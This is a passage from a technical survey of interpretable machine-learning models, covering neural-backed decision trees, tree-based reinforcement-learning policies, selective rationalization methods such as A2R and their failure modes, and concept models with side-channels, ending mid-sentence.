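*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) builds such a tree from the weights of an ordinary image classifier. The classifier's last layer has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the inner product of $w_k$ with the backbone's features $h$ is the logit for that class. A Neural-Backed Decision Tree (NBDT) replaces the softmax that normally follows with a series of decisions.

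The tree's shape comes from a network that has already been trained. A clustering algorithm scales the classes' weight vectors to the same length, pairs the most similar ones, and keeps merging groups until only one is left. Each class becomes a leaf. Each inner node gets a vector $n_i$, the average of the weight vectors of the classes below it. At node $i$, the probability of moving to child $j$ is

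$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(n_j \cdot h)}{\sum_{c} \exp(n_c \cdot h)}$$

where the sum runs over the node's children $c$. The probability of a class is the product of these probabilities along the path from the root, and the prediction is the class with the highest product.

The softmax and the tree can give different answers from the same logits. Suppose the logits for a picture are 4.0 for ship, 0 for truck, 3.2 for cat and 2.8 for dog. The softmax gives ship a probability of 0.57 and cat 0.25, so it predicts a ship. In the tree, ship and truck share a node with an average of 2.0, and cat and dog share one with an average of 3.0, so the root gives the animal node a probability of 0.73. Cat ends up with a probability of 0.44 and ship with 0.26, so the tree predicts a cat.

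An ordinary classifier has no reason to avoid this, because its loss only requires the correct class to have a higher logit than each of the others. Wan and colleagues therefore add a tree supervision loss, which is the cross-entropy between the tree's class probabilities and the label:

$$L = \beta_t\,L(\text{softmax}, \text{label}) + \omega_t\,L(\text{tree}, \text{label})$$

The weights $\beta_t$ and $\omega_t$ correspond to $a$ and $b$ in the general objective of the previous section, and there is no agreement loss. If the picture in the example is a ship, the softmax loss has a gradient of +0.01 on the truck logit and lowers it slightly. The tree loss has a gradient of about −0.35 and raises it, because a higher truck logit raises the root's probability for the vehicles. The tree loss trains the network to recognise the group as well as the class.

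During training, the softmax weight $\beta_t$ decays linearly, while the tree weight $\omega_t$ rises linearly from zero to 0.5 on the CIFAR datasets and to 5 on the larger TinyImageNet and ImageNet (an appendix gives 1 and 10). Early in training, the class vectors and their averages are close to meaningless, so a strong tree loss would slow learning. Wan and colleagues retrain the network from scratch with this loss, using the tree shape they took from the first network. They fine-tune the first network only if they can't reproduce its accuracy by retraining.

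The schedule of loss weights affects accuracy a good deal. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the 18-layer network ResNet18 reaches 75.92%, and a plain decision tree grown on its features reaches 64.45%. An NBDT reaches 61.93% with no tree loss, 74.92% with a constant weight on the tree loss, and 77.09% with the changing weights, which is higher than the original network. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the network EfficientNet reaches 77.23% and its tree 76.60%.

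### What the tree adds and what it drops

The softmax and the tree use the same weights, so dropping the softmax at inference removes no parameters. Wan and colleagues show that an inner node's score is the average of the logits below it, and their software computes the whole tree from the network's logits. The tree therefore still needs the full opaque backbone at inference.

Wan and colleagues report the retrained network's accuracy when its answer comes from the softmax, from the tree with all paths compared, and from a single path that takes the more likely branch at each node. Reporting all three makes it possible to separate the effect of training with a tree from the effect of answering with one. WideResNet is a larger network than ResNet18, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

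| Dataset and network | Original, softmax | Retrained, softmax | Retrained, all paths | Retrained, single path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% | 74.29% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.87% | 82.97% | 82.21% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 64.13% | 66.55% | 64.23% | 61.60% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 67.65% | 68.51% | 67.72% | 64.39% |

On CIFAR-100, almost all of the improvement comes from retraining the network. The retrained ResNet18 gains 1.04 points with its softmax and 1.17 with the tree, so using the tree loses no accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the tree matches the original ResNet18 but is 2.3 points less accurate than the retrained network's softmax, or 2.8 points using the slightly lower tree accuracy in an appendix. Comparing the tree only with the original network hides this loss.

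The last two columns differ because a single path can't recover from an early mistake. Suppose the root gives animals 0.55 and vehicles 0.45. If the animal node splits evenly between cat and dog, each ends up at 0.275. If the vehicle node gives ship 0.9, ship ends up at 0.405 and wins, although the root favoured animals. Wan and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it does raise accuracy. But the explanation then reads "vehicle, 45%; ship, 90%", which doesn't show why the less likely branch won. It won because the animal node split its probability evenly between cat and dog, and that node is not on the path.

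When a tree computes its answer from all paths, a complete explanation has to include every node. A binary tree over 100 classes has 99 inner nodes, while a single path goes through only a few of them. Frosst and Hinton raised the same objection to averaging the predictions of all their leaves, which was marginally more accurate but meant that the explanation had to include every filter. Their tree answers from the most probable leaf instead, which makes the explanation shorter. But finding that leaf also involves comparing paths, so their list of filters can leave out the deciding node too.

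Following a single path fully explains the tree's decision, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18 falls to 74.29%, below that of the original network. If Wan and colleagues measured both methods on the same trained network, following a single path and comparing all paths must give different answers on at least 2.8% of the test images. The larger WideResNet loses much less on CIFAR-100 and stays just above its original accuracy. On TinyImageNet, both networks lose between two and four points.

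The effect of hardening varies just as much for other soft trees. Panda and colleagues tested Adaptive Neural Trees, which have small neural networks at their nodes. Hardening did not change accuracy on MNIST, where the trees had only about two decision nodes. On SensIT, a larger table of sensor data, average accuracy fell from 84.20% to 76.36%. The results varied widely between runs, so some trees probably kept most of their accuracy while others lost much of it.

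### Whether people can use the explanations

Wan and colleagues tested their explanations on people, using a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In one survey, each participant saw three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to identify it. Participants got 237 of 600 responses right when shown the tree's decisions and 87 of 600 when shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the prediction. Guessing would get about 200 right, so the tree helped only a little, and the saliency map score is too far below chance to be a fair baseline for the nearly threefold improvement that Wan and colleagues report. The survey also hid the tree's final decision, where about 37% of its errors occur, which made the task harder than it would be in use.

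Another survey used images so blurred that people had to rely on the models. Participants saw the tree's prediction with its path, and a different prediction from the original network with a saliency map. They followed the tree in 312 of 600 responses and the network in 167, although each model was right on only 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is evidence of plausibility, because the path made people more willing to accept predictions that were usually wrong.

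The names of the decisions can also mislead. Clustering produces unnamed groups, so Wan and colleagues take names from WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, and test them on images from classes absent from the network's training data. The "animal or vehicle" node sent 74.79% of these images to the correct side, compared with 66.08% for the ordinary network's predictions. But the tree also put 88% of seashore photographs in a group of vehicles with blue backgrounds, mostly as ships. The node had learned something about water as well as vehicles, so the name "vehicle" is incomplete.

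Soft trees can be hard to read even when every input has a clear name. In CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the root of one hard tree checks whether a single velocity is at most −0.8. The root of a soft tree for the same task computes

$$\sigma(-1.14s_0 - 0.30s_1 + 0.94s_2 + 0.11s_3 + 0.99)$$

where $s_0$ to $s_3$ are the positions and velocities of the cart and pole. The result is only a probability, and later nodes add more sums like it. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* reaches a similar verdict from a different task: this 2026 paper found its soft tree nearly as capable as a neural network, but with more than 400 parameters and little or no interpretability.

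### Trees that choose actions

Both examples come from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of labels. It observes a state, such as the angle of the pole, chooses an action, and receives a reward. The function that chooses the actions is the policy. Many training methods use an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts the total reward still to come from each state. If the critic predicts 20 and the actor goes on to collect 26, its action did better than expected by 6. This difference estimates the advantage:

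$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected future reward from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in that state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only the actor chooses actions, so developers can delete the critic once training ends.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement in SYMPOL, with a tree as the actor and a neural network as the critic. Each node in the tree compares one feature with a threshold. A small change in a threshold usually leaves the chosen action the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. SYMPOL therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds each decision to yes or no when computing the action but ignores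 the rounding when computing the gradient. This gradient is approximate, but the tree makes yes-or-no decisions throughout training and needs no conversion afterwards.

A teacher outputs actions for the tree to copy, but its policy may be too complex for a small tree, which *SPOT* (2025) calls a fundamental limitation of imitation. A critic only estimates expected reward, so the tree can learn a simpler policy. SYMPOL's actor and critic share no backbone, so deleting the critic removes the whole opaque branch, whereas an NBDT keeps almost all of the original network.

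Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with a neural policy, with trees that imitate the neural policy, and with a soft tree that they converted into a hard one after training. The table gives average rewards over 25 evaluations (higher is better).

| Task | Neural policy | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Converted soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 |
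| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 |
| MountainCar | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −1,343 |

SYMPOL does about as well as the neural policy on three of the five tasks. Its advantage over distilled trees is largest on Pendulum, where they lose most of their teacher's performance. On LunarLander, it does much worse than the neural policy but still beats the other trees. SYMPOL's trees are also fairly small, averaging 50.5 nodes after pruning, compared with 291.6 for distilled trees of depth 8.

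The neural critic appears to be important. When Marton and colleagues gave the critic the same architecture and settings as the actor, the score fell from 500 to 136 on CartPole and from −323 to −1,219 on Pendulum. No other change they tested hurt performance as much on average. The test doesn't isolate the neural network's contribution, because the settings changed along with the architecture.

Their search for the best settings for soft trees could select either a neural network or a soft tree as the critic. It selected the neural critic on all five control tasks in the table, but the soft tree on four of five tasks set in a small grid world. An opaque critic may therefore matter most where the value of a state depends on the physics of moving objects.

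One of the grid tasks shows how a readable policy can reveal a flaw. The agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and in training the goal is always in the top right corner. SYMPOL solved the task, but its tree contained no test for the goal. The policy followed the wall and avoided lava, which happened to lead to the corner. Marton and colleagues predicted from the tree that the policy would fail if the goal moved, and it did. The neural policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by reading them. After retraining with random positions, the tree included tests for the goal and solved the new versions.

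Panda and colleagues have since narrowed the gap on LunarLander. Their tree of depth 5, with at most 32 leaves, scored 252.5, compared with 245 for a neural policy with about as many parameters. VIPER, a well-known method for imitating a neural policy, scored 86.73 with more than 1,300 leaves. They trained their trees with PPO and SAC, standard methods that also train a critic, but don't report how much the critic contributes.

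However, each node in the better tree weighs all eight features of the lander's state at once. A competing method with one feature per node scored −85 in the same comparison, close to SYMPOL's −57. This suggests that the limit of one feature per node causes much of the loss on LunarLander, more than the use of a tree does. A person following the better tree has to check at most five weighted sums instead of a longer series of simple comparisons. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) keeps to one feature per node and extends the method to weighted groups of trees, which trade some interpretability for performance.

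Recent work still uses imitation but tries to make better use of each node. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) distils a heating controller into trees with 3 to 31 decision nodes. It grows each tree step by step, adding nodes only where they help instead of filling every level. Given enough nodes, these uneven trees came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size. Growing them gradually also made training more stable, because a change near the top of a full tree can disrupt everything below it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) instead distils a neural actor into a large tree and then prunes it in steps.

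Some distilled trees are too large for anyone to read in full. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 inner nodes at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. A person can still follow one decision through 15 or 20 comparisons, and software can check the whole tree for unsafe behaviour. The check applies to the neural policy only if the tree and the policy always agree, so developers who rely on the check should deploy the tree.

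## A soft-attention branch that trains a text selector

Decision trees work best when the input is a short list of named features. Text doesn't come in that form, so interpretable models for text often use selective rationalization instead. In this design, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016, a selector (most papers call it the generator) picks a rationale, and a predictor answers from that rationale alone.

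For a text $x$, the selector outputs a probability for each possible selection. These probabilities are its policy, $\pi$. A mask $M$ drawn from them keeps the selected sentences and replaces the others with zeros. The selector and the predictor $f$, which has parameters $\theta$, both minimise the predictor's expected cross-entropy $\ell$:

$$L_r(\pi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(y, f_\theta(M \odot x)\big)\right], \qquad M \sim \pi(x)$$

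Keeping or dropping a sentence is a yes-or-no choice, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through it. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled selections and made those with a low loss more likely. This gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, which makes training slow and unstable.

### How the selector and predictor get stuck

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* describes another difficulty besides noise, a trap called interlocking that would remain even with exact gradients. Its example is a text of two sentences, where sentence 1 is more informative than sentence 2. The table gives the payoff (the negative of the loss), which is the same for both parts of the model.

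| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best payoff is −1, but a model that starts in the bottom right corner, where the payoff is −2, tends to stay there. The payoff drops to −10 if only the selector changes and to −20 if only the predictor changes. The corner is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither component can improve the payoff by changing alone.

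The selector could also change gradually, by picking sentence 1 with a probability $\pi_1$ that rises from 0 to 1. With the numbers in the table, the expected loss is $20 - 19\pi_1$ for a predictor fitted to sentence 1 and $2 + 8\pi_1$ for one fitted to sentence 2. If the predictor always refits to whichever is lower, the selector's loss is

$$L_r^*(\pi_1) = \min(20 - 19\pi_1,\; 2 + 8\pi_1)$$

This starts at 2, rises to about 7.3 when $\pi_1$ is two thirds, and then falls to 1. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it would not get past the peak.

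The curve has this shape because the loss of any fixed predictor is an average over the selections, weighted by their probabilities, so it is a straight line in $\pi$. The minimum of several straight lines is concave, which means it never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points. One predictor trained on a mixture of selections therefore can't do better than separate predictors that each specialise in one. A concave loss has its minima at the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice, and a bad corner can be one of these minima.

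A concave loss can have a trap, but doesn't always. If one predictor could handle both sentences as well as the two specialists do, the loss would fall in a straight line from 2 to 1. Instead, it rises before it falls because the predictor does badly on sentences it hasn't trained on.

### Why soft attention helps, and where it misleads

Soft attention gives every sentence a weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes the whole weighted text to the predictor. The averaging now happens in the input, before the predictor and the loss function, so the upward curve of the loss function can offset the effect of specialisation. The A2R paper proves that the resulting loss $L_a^*(\alpha)$ is convex, with no hill between two valleys, under three conditions:

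- For any fixed predictor, the loss curves upward in the attention weights at a rate of at least $\mu$.
- A predictor tuned for the weights $\alpha'$ but used with $\alpha$ has a loss at most $\frac{l}{2}\|\alpha - \alpha'\|^2$ above that of a predictor tuned for $\alpha$.
- $\mu$ is at least as large as $l$.

These are strong conditions for a neural network. For example, the first fails for a predictor that ignores its input, because its loss does not change with the weights. However, the proof only needs this condition to hold for predictors that are optimal for some set of weights. The paper argues that the conditions can hold if the loss function curves strongly enough and the predictor's capacity is limited, but it concedes that some may be impossible to check in practice.

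The paper also proves convexity for a predictor flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss, provided that no two sentences have vectors pointing in the same direction. Scaling a vector by a positive number does not change its direction, so such a predictor could recover the whole text from any set of positive weights. But its loss would then be the same for every such set, and the selector would get no gradient towards the best sentence. The soft branch therefore helps train the selector only if its predictor is limited enough that the loss depends on the weights.

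Soft attention also has an unfaithful optimum. Its loss is usually lowest when several sentences have some weight, because each adds information. In the paper's illustration, the less informative sentence has the larger weight at the minimum, so a user who took the highest-weighted sentence as the explanation would pick the wrong one. Lei and colleagues found some evidence of this problem in 2016, when their selector reached 96% extraction accuracy on beer reviews, compared with 81% for an attention model.

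When all the weight is on one sentence (a corner), soft attention and hard selection pass on the same text, so their losses are equal. A2R is meant to produce a loss between the two that is easier to descend than hard selection's and has its minimum close to a corner.

### The design of A2R

The selector in A2R is a recurrent network that gives each sentence a weight. The soft-attention predictor, which is the opaque branch, multiplies its internal values for each sentence by that sentence's weight. The same weights determine which text goes to the selected-text predictor. The theory treats them as the probabilities of selecting each sentence, but the implementation keeps a preset share of the text, choosing the parts with the highest weights.

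The selected-text predictor minimises $L_r + \lambda D_{JS}$, where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions. The selector and the soft-attention predictor minimise $L_a + \lambda D_{JS}$.

| Part of the model | Label loss it trains on | Gradient from the agreement loss | At inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Soft-attention predictor's | Only through the soft-attention predictor | Kept |
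| Soft-attention predictor | Its own | Yes | Dropped |
| Selected-text predictor | Its own | Yes | Kept |

The selector receives no gradient from the selected-text predictor, partly because computing that gradient would require the noisy sampling described above. This weakens the feedback loop that causes interlocking. The selected-text predictor may still be good only at sentences about colour, but its low loss on them no longer directly trains the selector to choose them.

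The agreement loss keeps the soft attention fairly close to a real selection. If the weights are spread over five sentences, the soft-attention predictor has information that the selected-text predictor lacks, so their answers tend to differ. Moving the weight onto one sentence brings the answers closer together. The weight could move onto the wrong sentence, but that would usually raise the soft-attention predictor's label loss. A larger $\lambda$ moves the selector's loss closer to the concave curve of hard selection.

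The predictors share a recurrent network, which also trains on every sentence through the soft branch. This somewhat prepares the selected-text predictor for sentences that the selector has never passed to it. The experiments don't separate this benefit from that of the agreement loss.

### What the soft branch adds

The A2R researchers compared their model with their own version of Lei and colleagues' design, which has the same kind of networks but no soft branch. They scored each model by its rationale F1, which measures how well the words the model selects match those human annotators marked. The beer tests used 994 annotated reviews. In these tests, "palate" means how the beer feels in the mouth.

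| Test | Rationale F1 without the soft branch | Rationale F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Palate, planted punctuation at 0.7 | 47.3 | 50.1 |
| Palate, planted punctuation at 0.75 | 0.6 | 47.9 |
| Palate, planted punctuation at 0.8 | 0.6 | 43.5 |
| Palate, 10 epochs on first sentences | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| Palate, 15 epochs on first sentences | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| Palate, 20 epochs on first sentences | 0.6 | 0.6 |
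| Standard appearance | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Standard smell | 65.9 | 70.0 |
| Standard palate | 51.0 | 58.0 |
| Film reviews | 24.1 | 34.9 |

In the punctuation experiment, the researchers added a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review. At the 0.8 setting, the mark matched the rating in 80% of reviews. The sentence about palate predicts the rating better, but the punctuation is easier to learn. Without the soft branch, the selector chose the first sentence in every test review, although that sentence is almost never about palate. Adding the branch reduced this to 29.6%. Accuracy was similar, at 82.0% without the branch and 83.6% with it. These test reviews had no added marks. When the researchers added them, A2R's F1 fell from 43.5 to 38.6.

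The gains on ordinary reviews are smaller and appear where interlocking is likely. When the model without the soft branch trained on smell or palate, more than 20% of its selections in the first seven epochs came from sentences about the beer overall. The researchers saw no severe interlocking for appearance, and the soft branch made little difference there. On film reviews, where the models select words and phrases instead of whole sentences, A2R scored 34.9, against 32.2 for a published version of the older design that uses BERT, a large pretrained language model.

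In the pretraining tests, the predictor initially trained only on the first sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance. After 20 epochs of this on the palate task (Palate-Skew20), A2R failed as badly as the older design, choosing the first sentence in 97.0% of test reviews. The researchers then set $\lambda$ to zero, so that the selector trained on soft attention alone. It still chose the first sentence 97.3% of the time, with an F1 of 2.2. They suggest that the predictor had become so confident that its gradients were close to zero. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes the loss after the predictor has fully adapted to each set of weights, and gradient descent may never get that far.

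A2R worked reasonably well with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 2.0, and the main experiments used 1. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, to give the soft branch a head start, made results slightly worse in almost every setting, though there was a small gain for palate with punctuation at 0.8. By contrast, Parekh and colleagues' interpreter needed a delay before its agreement loss began.

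Schedules for other parts of the training have worked better. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) trains a selector for tabular data and gradually increases the penalty for keeping too many features. If the penalty is strong from the start, the selector can settle on a poor choice before the predictor has learned much. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) combines a text selector with distillation and uses one temperature schedule for both.

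### Later comparisons

A2R's advantage is less clear with BERT. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier paper's results on beer reviews. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reports its own comparison on film reviews and invasion biology abstracts.

| Test with BERT models | Rationale F1 without the soft branch | Rationale F1 with it |
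|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 20.0 | 25.9 |
| Beer smell | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| Beer palate | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| Film reviews | 44.9 | 43.3 |
| Biology abstracts | 28.6 | 28.7 |

The film scores are not comparable with those in the previous table, because Brinner and Zarrieß average over 19 cut-offs for how much text counts as selected. In their test, the soft branch did not help find the words that people marked. On the biology abstracts, A2R also classified worse, with an F1 of 0.654, compared with 0.753 without the soft branch and 0.776 for an ordinary classifier.

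The soft branch still helps on beer reviews, but FR, a simpler design from 2022, helps more, though only slightly on appearance. FR shares one encoder between the selector and the predictor and has no second predictor. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, FR scored 26.4 on appearance, 34.8 on smell and 30.9 on palate, while A2R scored 25.9, 29.8 and 25.4.

A stronger language model may also make the underlying problem worse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) finds that spurious links between parts of a text are stronger in BERT's internal representations than in those of a recurrent network. A sentence about smell can then help predict the appearance rating, so the predictor does well even when the selector picks the wrong text.

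*Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) argues that soft attention only reduces interlocking, as the palate failure suggests. Its method, GenSPP, keeps a population of selectors. It freezes each selector and trains a new predictor for it from scratch, so no predictor keeps what it learned from an earlier selector. It then scores the pair on accuracy and on how short and unbroken the selected text is. GenSPP creates the next generation by mixing and randomly changing the parameters of existing selectors, and is more likely to use those with high scores.

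On short social media posts with hate-speech labels, GenSPP reached a rationale F1 of 42.6. G-RAT, a later design that also uses soft attention as a guide, reached only 36.2, but its classification F1 was higher, at 73.9 against 69.7. Ruggeri and Signorelli then gave the selectors a bad start by training them to signal the label with the first word. G-RAT's rationale F1 fell from 36.2 to 34.3, while FR's fell from 31.2 to 7.2. This is good evidence that soft guidance protects against a bad start, even if training can still get stuck in a poor solution.

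These posts were at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, yet GenSPP took about 78 minutes per run, compared with about 4 minutes for the other methods. Ruggeri and Signorelli left out beer reviews because they found overlap between the training and test data, small test sets and only one annotator per review. The overlap affects both sides of the A2R comparison, so it doesn't explain why the soft branch helped, but it makes the exact scores less reliable.

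### An opaque selector can give away the answer

Even a selector that avoids interlocking is an opaque network that processes the whole text. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth et al., 2021) argues that the selector could work out the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. In the paper's example, an ordinary classifier labels a full review, and the selector picks the first word if the label is positive or the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier learns this code and becomes as accurate as the first. Its answer depends only on the selected words, even though they don't explain why the review is positive or negative.

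The selector could also use a less obvious code, picking the three most positive words when the hidden classifier's answer is positive and the three most negative words otherwise. The selection would look like a sensible explanation, but the hidden classifier would still make the decision. Zheng and colleagues add that one neural network could learn to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together, so there would be no separate classifier to find.

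*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) describes a 2019 case in which researchers gave a selector the label that a full-text classifier had predicted. The selector learned to signal that label to its predictor in code, for example by selecting a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how predictable selectors are. They replaced single words in film review sentences with close synonyms and kept only the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. The selection still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for another, usually by a single word. In the less stable model, over 70% of these changes were to words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right,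 close to chance. The study shows that people can't easily tell why a selector chose one word over another. It doesn't show that either model used a code, and it didn't include A2R.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* replies that the soft training path and the attention-based selection make A2R more interpretable, which could reduce the problem, but it reports no experiment to support this. A better argument, based on the gradient paths, is that A2R never directly trains the selector to make the selected-text predictor right, and the soft-attention predictor already has the whole review, so it has less need for a code from the selector. But if the soft-attention predictor is limited, the selector could still help it by encoding the answer in the attention weights. The selected-text predictor could then learn the same code, because the selection comes from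 those weights.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a selector trained jointly with a predictor can encode predictions in its selections. Training the two separately gives stronger protection against this. The paper's method, REAL-X, first trains the predictor on random subsets of the input and then trains the selector. The predictor therefore can't learn the selector's code, but it has to handle a huge number of possible subsets, which is hard when the input has many parts.

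A selector can also pass information to the predictor through what it omits. Ellinson and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 11 features, where the sign of one feature decides which formula produces the answer. A selector can drop that feature whenever it is positive, and the predictor can learn that a zero in its place means "positive". The prediction stays correct, but the explanation leaves out a feature that always matters. Ellinson and colleagues prove that a jointly trained model can omit the feature half the time without losing accuracy. Two earlier methods, INVASE and L2X, marked the feature as important in only about 51% and 58% of cases.

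They address this by filling the gaps with random values from the data instead of zeros, so the predictor can't easily tell which values are real. With this change, the median model found the feature every time. A2R also replaces unselected sentences with zeros, so the position of the remaining sentence could pass information to the predictor. Random filling may be harder to apply to text, because random words in the gaps are easy to recognise.

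Storek and colleagues gave A2R a BERT selector and, during training, added noise to the selection by replacing some of the less important selected words with random ones. This makes a code that relies on commas unreliable but mostly leaves words like "brilliant" in place. They report up to 21% higher rationale F1 than the same model without noise. Brinner and Zarrieß found a much smaller gain on film reviews, from 43.3 to 44.0, and a drop from 28.7 to 27.5 on biology abstracts.

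Liu and colleagues look for codes with an attacker, a second selector trained to pick text that makes the predictor answer wrongly. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick full stops from negative reviews. They then train the predictor to answer 50:50 on whatever the attacker picks. Adding this training to Lei and colleagues' design raised rationale F1 in all nine beer settings, by up to 9 points. The attacker succeeded often before the change and about half the time after it. Its success before the change doesn't prove that a code existed, because many reviews mix praise and criticism, so the attacker can pick genuine criticism from a positive review.

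Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on fragments from a selector that had no incentive to choose useful text. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. The first predictor was less accurate on new reviews, so memorisation probably explains much of the 95%. Even so, a predictor that can fit meaningless fragments during training gives the selector misleading feedback.

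GenSPP may also have a signalling problem. It learned to select nothing from posts without hate speech, which Ruggeri and Signorelli present as useful flexibility, but the predictor can then infer the label from the empty selection alone. For those posts, the selector has in effect done the classification, and the user has no text to inspect.

Brinner and Zarrieß reverse the design to avoid codes. Their model answers from the full text and also scores each word's importance to that answer. To train the scores, they run the text through the model twice more, once with only the important words, which should give the right answer, and once with only the rest, which should not. These two passes train only the scores, so the classifier never learns to answer from selected words and can't learn a code in them.

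On film reviews, the reversed model had a rationale F1 of 46.6, compared with 43.3 for A2R. Removing the words it scored highest also lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.32 for A2R. But the model lacks the main guarantee of selective rationalization, because any word in the text can still affect the answer. It still uses the opaque branch at inference and adds an explanation that a user has to trust or test separately.

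## Concept models with an opaque side-channel

A text selector can choose from everything in the text, but a concept model has only the concepts that its developers thought to label. Barbiero and colleagues describe what such a model can lose with a chain of inequalities:

$$I(Y;\hat Y)\;\le\; I(Y;C)\;\le\; I(Y;X)$$

Here the mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how much information the input $X$ carries about the answer $Y$. The concepts $C$ can't carry more, because the model computes them from the input. They carry less if, for example, the answer depends on texture and the only concepts are roundness and size. The prediction $\hat Y$ can lose more information if the function from concepts to answer is too simple. For instance, a weighted sum can't make full use of a concept whose square determines the answer. A side-channel can make up for both losses.

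In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured the effect by deleting concepts from two complete sets. They cut one set from 112 concepts to 22, for photographs of 200 bird species, and the other from 85 to 9, for photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The concept models in the table predict each concept as a yes or no.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
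|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Predicted concepts only | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Predicted concepts and side-channel | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Linear layer on the true concept labels | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On the animals, the model beats a linear layer given the true concept labels, so the side-channel must carry information that the nine concepts lack. On the birds, the 22 true concept labels would be enough for 84.9% accuracy, so much of the loss comes from mispredicted concepts, and the side-channel partly compensates for those mistakes. With the full concept sets, the side-channel added only about two points of accuracy for birds and half a point for animals.

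Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, point out that developers can also improve the list of concepts if they can tell it is inadequate. Their method is to look for contradictions. For example, someone who believes the Earth is flat expects anyone moving towards the North Pole to move away from the South Pole. But a diver can get closer to both, which makes sense only if the list of concepts includes depth.

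A side-channel needs no new labels, but nobody chooses what it learns. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021) tested an early version on synthetic data, where the answer is yes if at least two of three independent concepts are true. They labelled two of the concepts and gave the model one extra, unlabelled value that could represent the third. Across runs, this value predicted the third concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and they concluded that it did not consistently align with the concept.

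However, an unlabelled value has no fixed sign. If it learned the concept with the sign reversed, its AUC would be near 0, but it would be as useful to the model as a value with an AUC near 1. If ±0.4 is a standard deviation, many runs must have had AUCs far from 0.5, so the value may often have learned the concept, with a sign that varied between runs. It also sometimes carried information about the two labelled concepts, so a person still couldn't assume that it represented the third.

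### Default mode and bottleneck mode

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes the general design as $f(\hat c, \psi(x))$, where $\hat c$ is the predicted concepts and $\psi(x)$ is any unconstrained representation of the input. Perfect concept scores therefore don't guarantee that the model uses them. Debot and Marra test this by comparing the model's answers with the side-channel on and off. In default mode, the probability of an answer is

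$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z} p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

where $z$ is the side-channel's output. Bottleneck mode uses a fixed $p(z)$ instead of $p(z\mid x)$. For a side-channel that outputs a list of numbers, this can be the average list over the training data or a list that the model learns for this purpose.

Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same answer:

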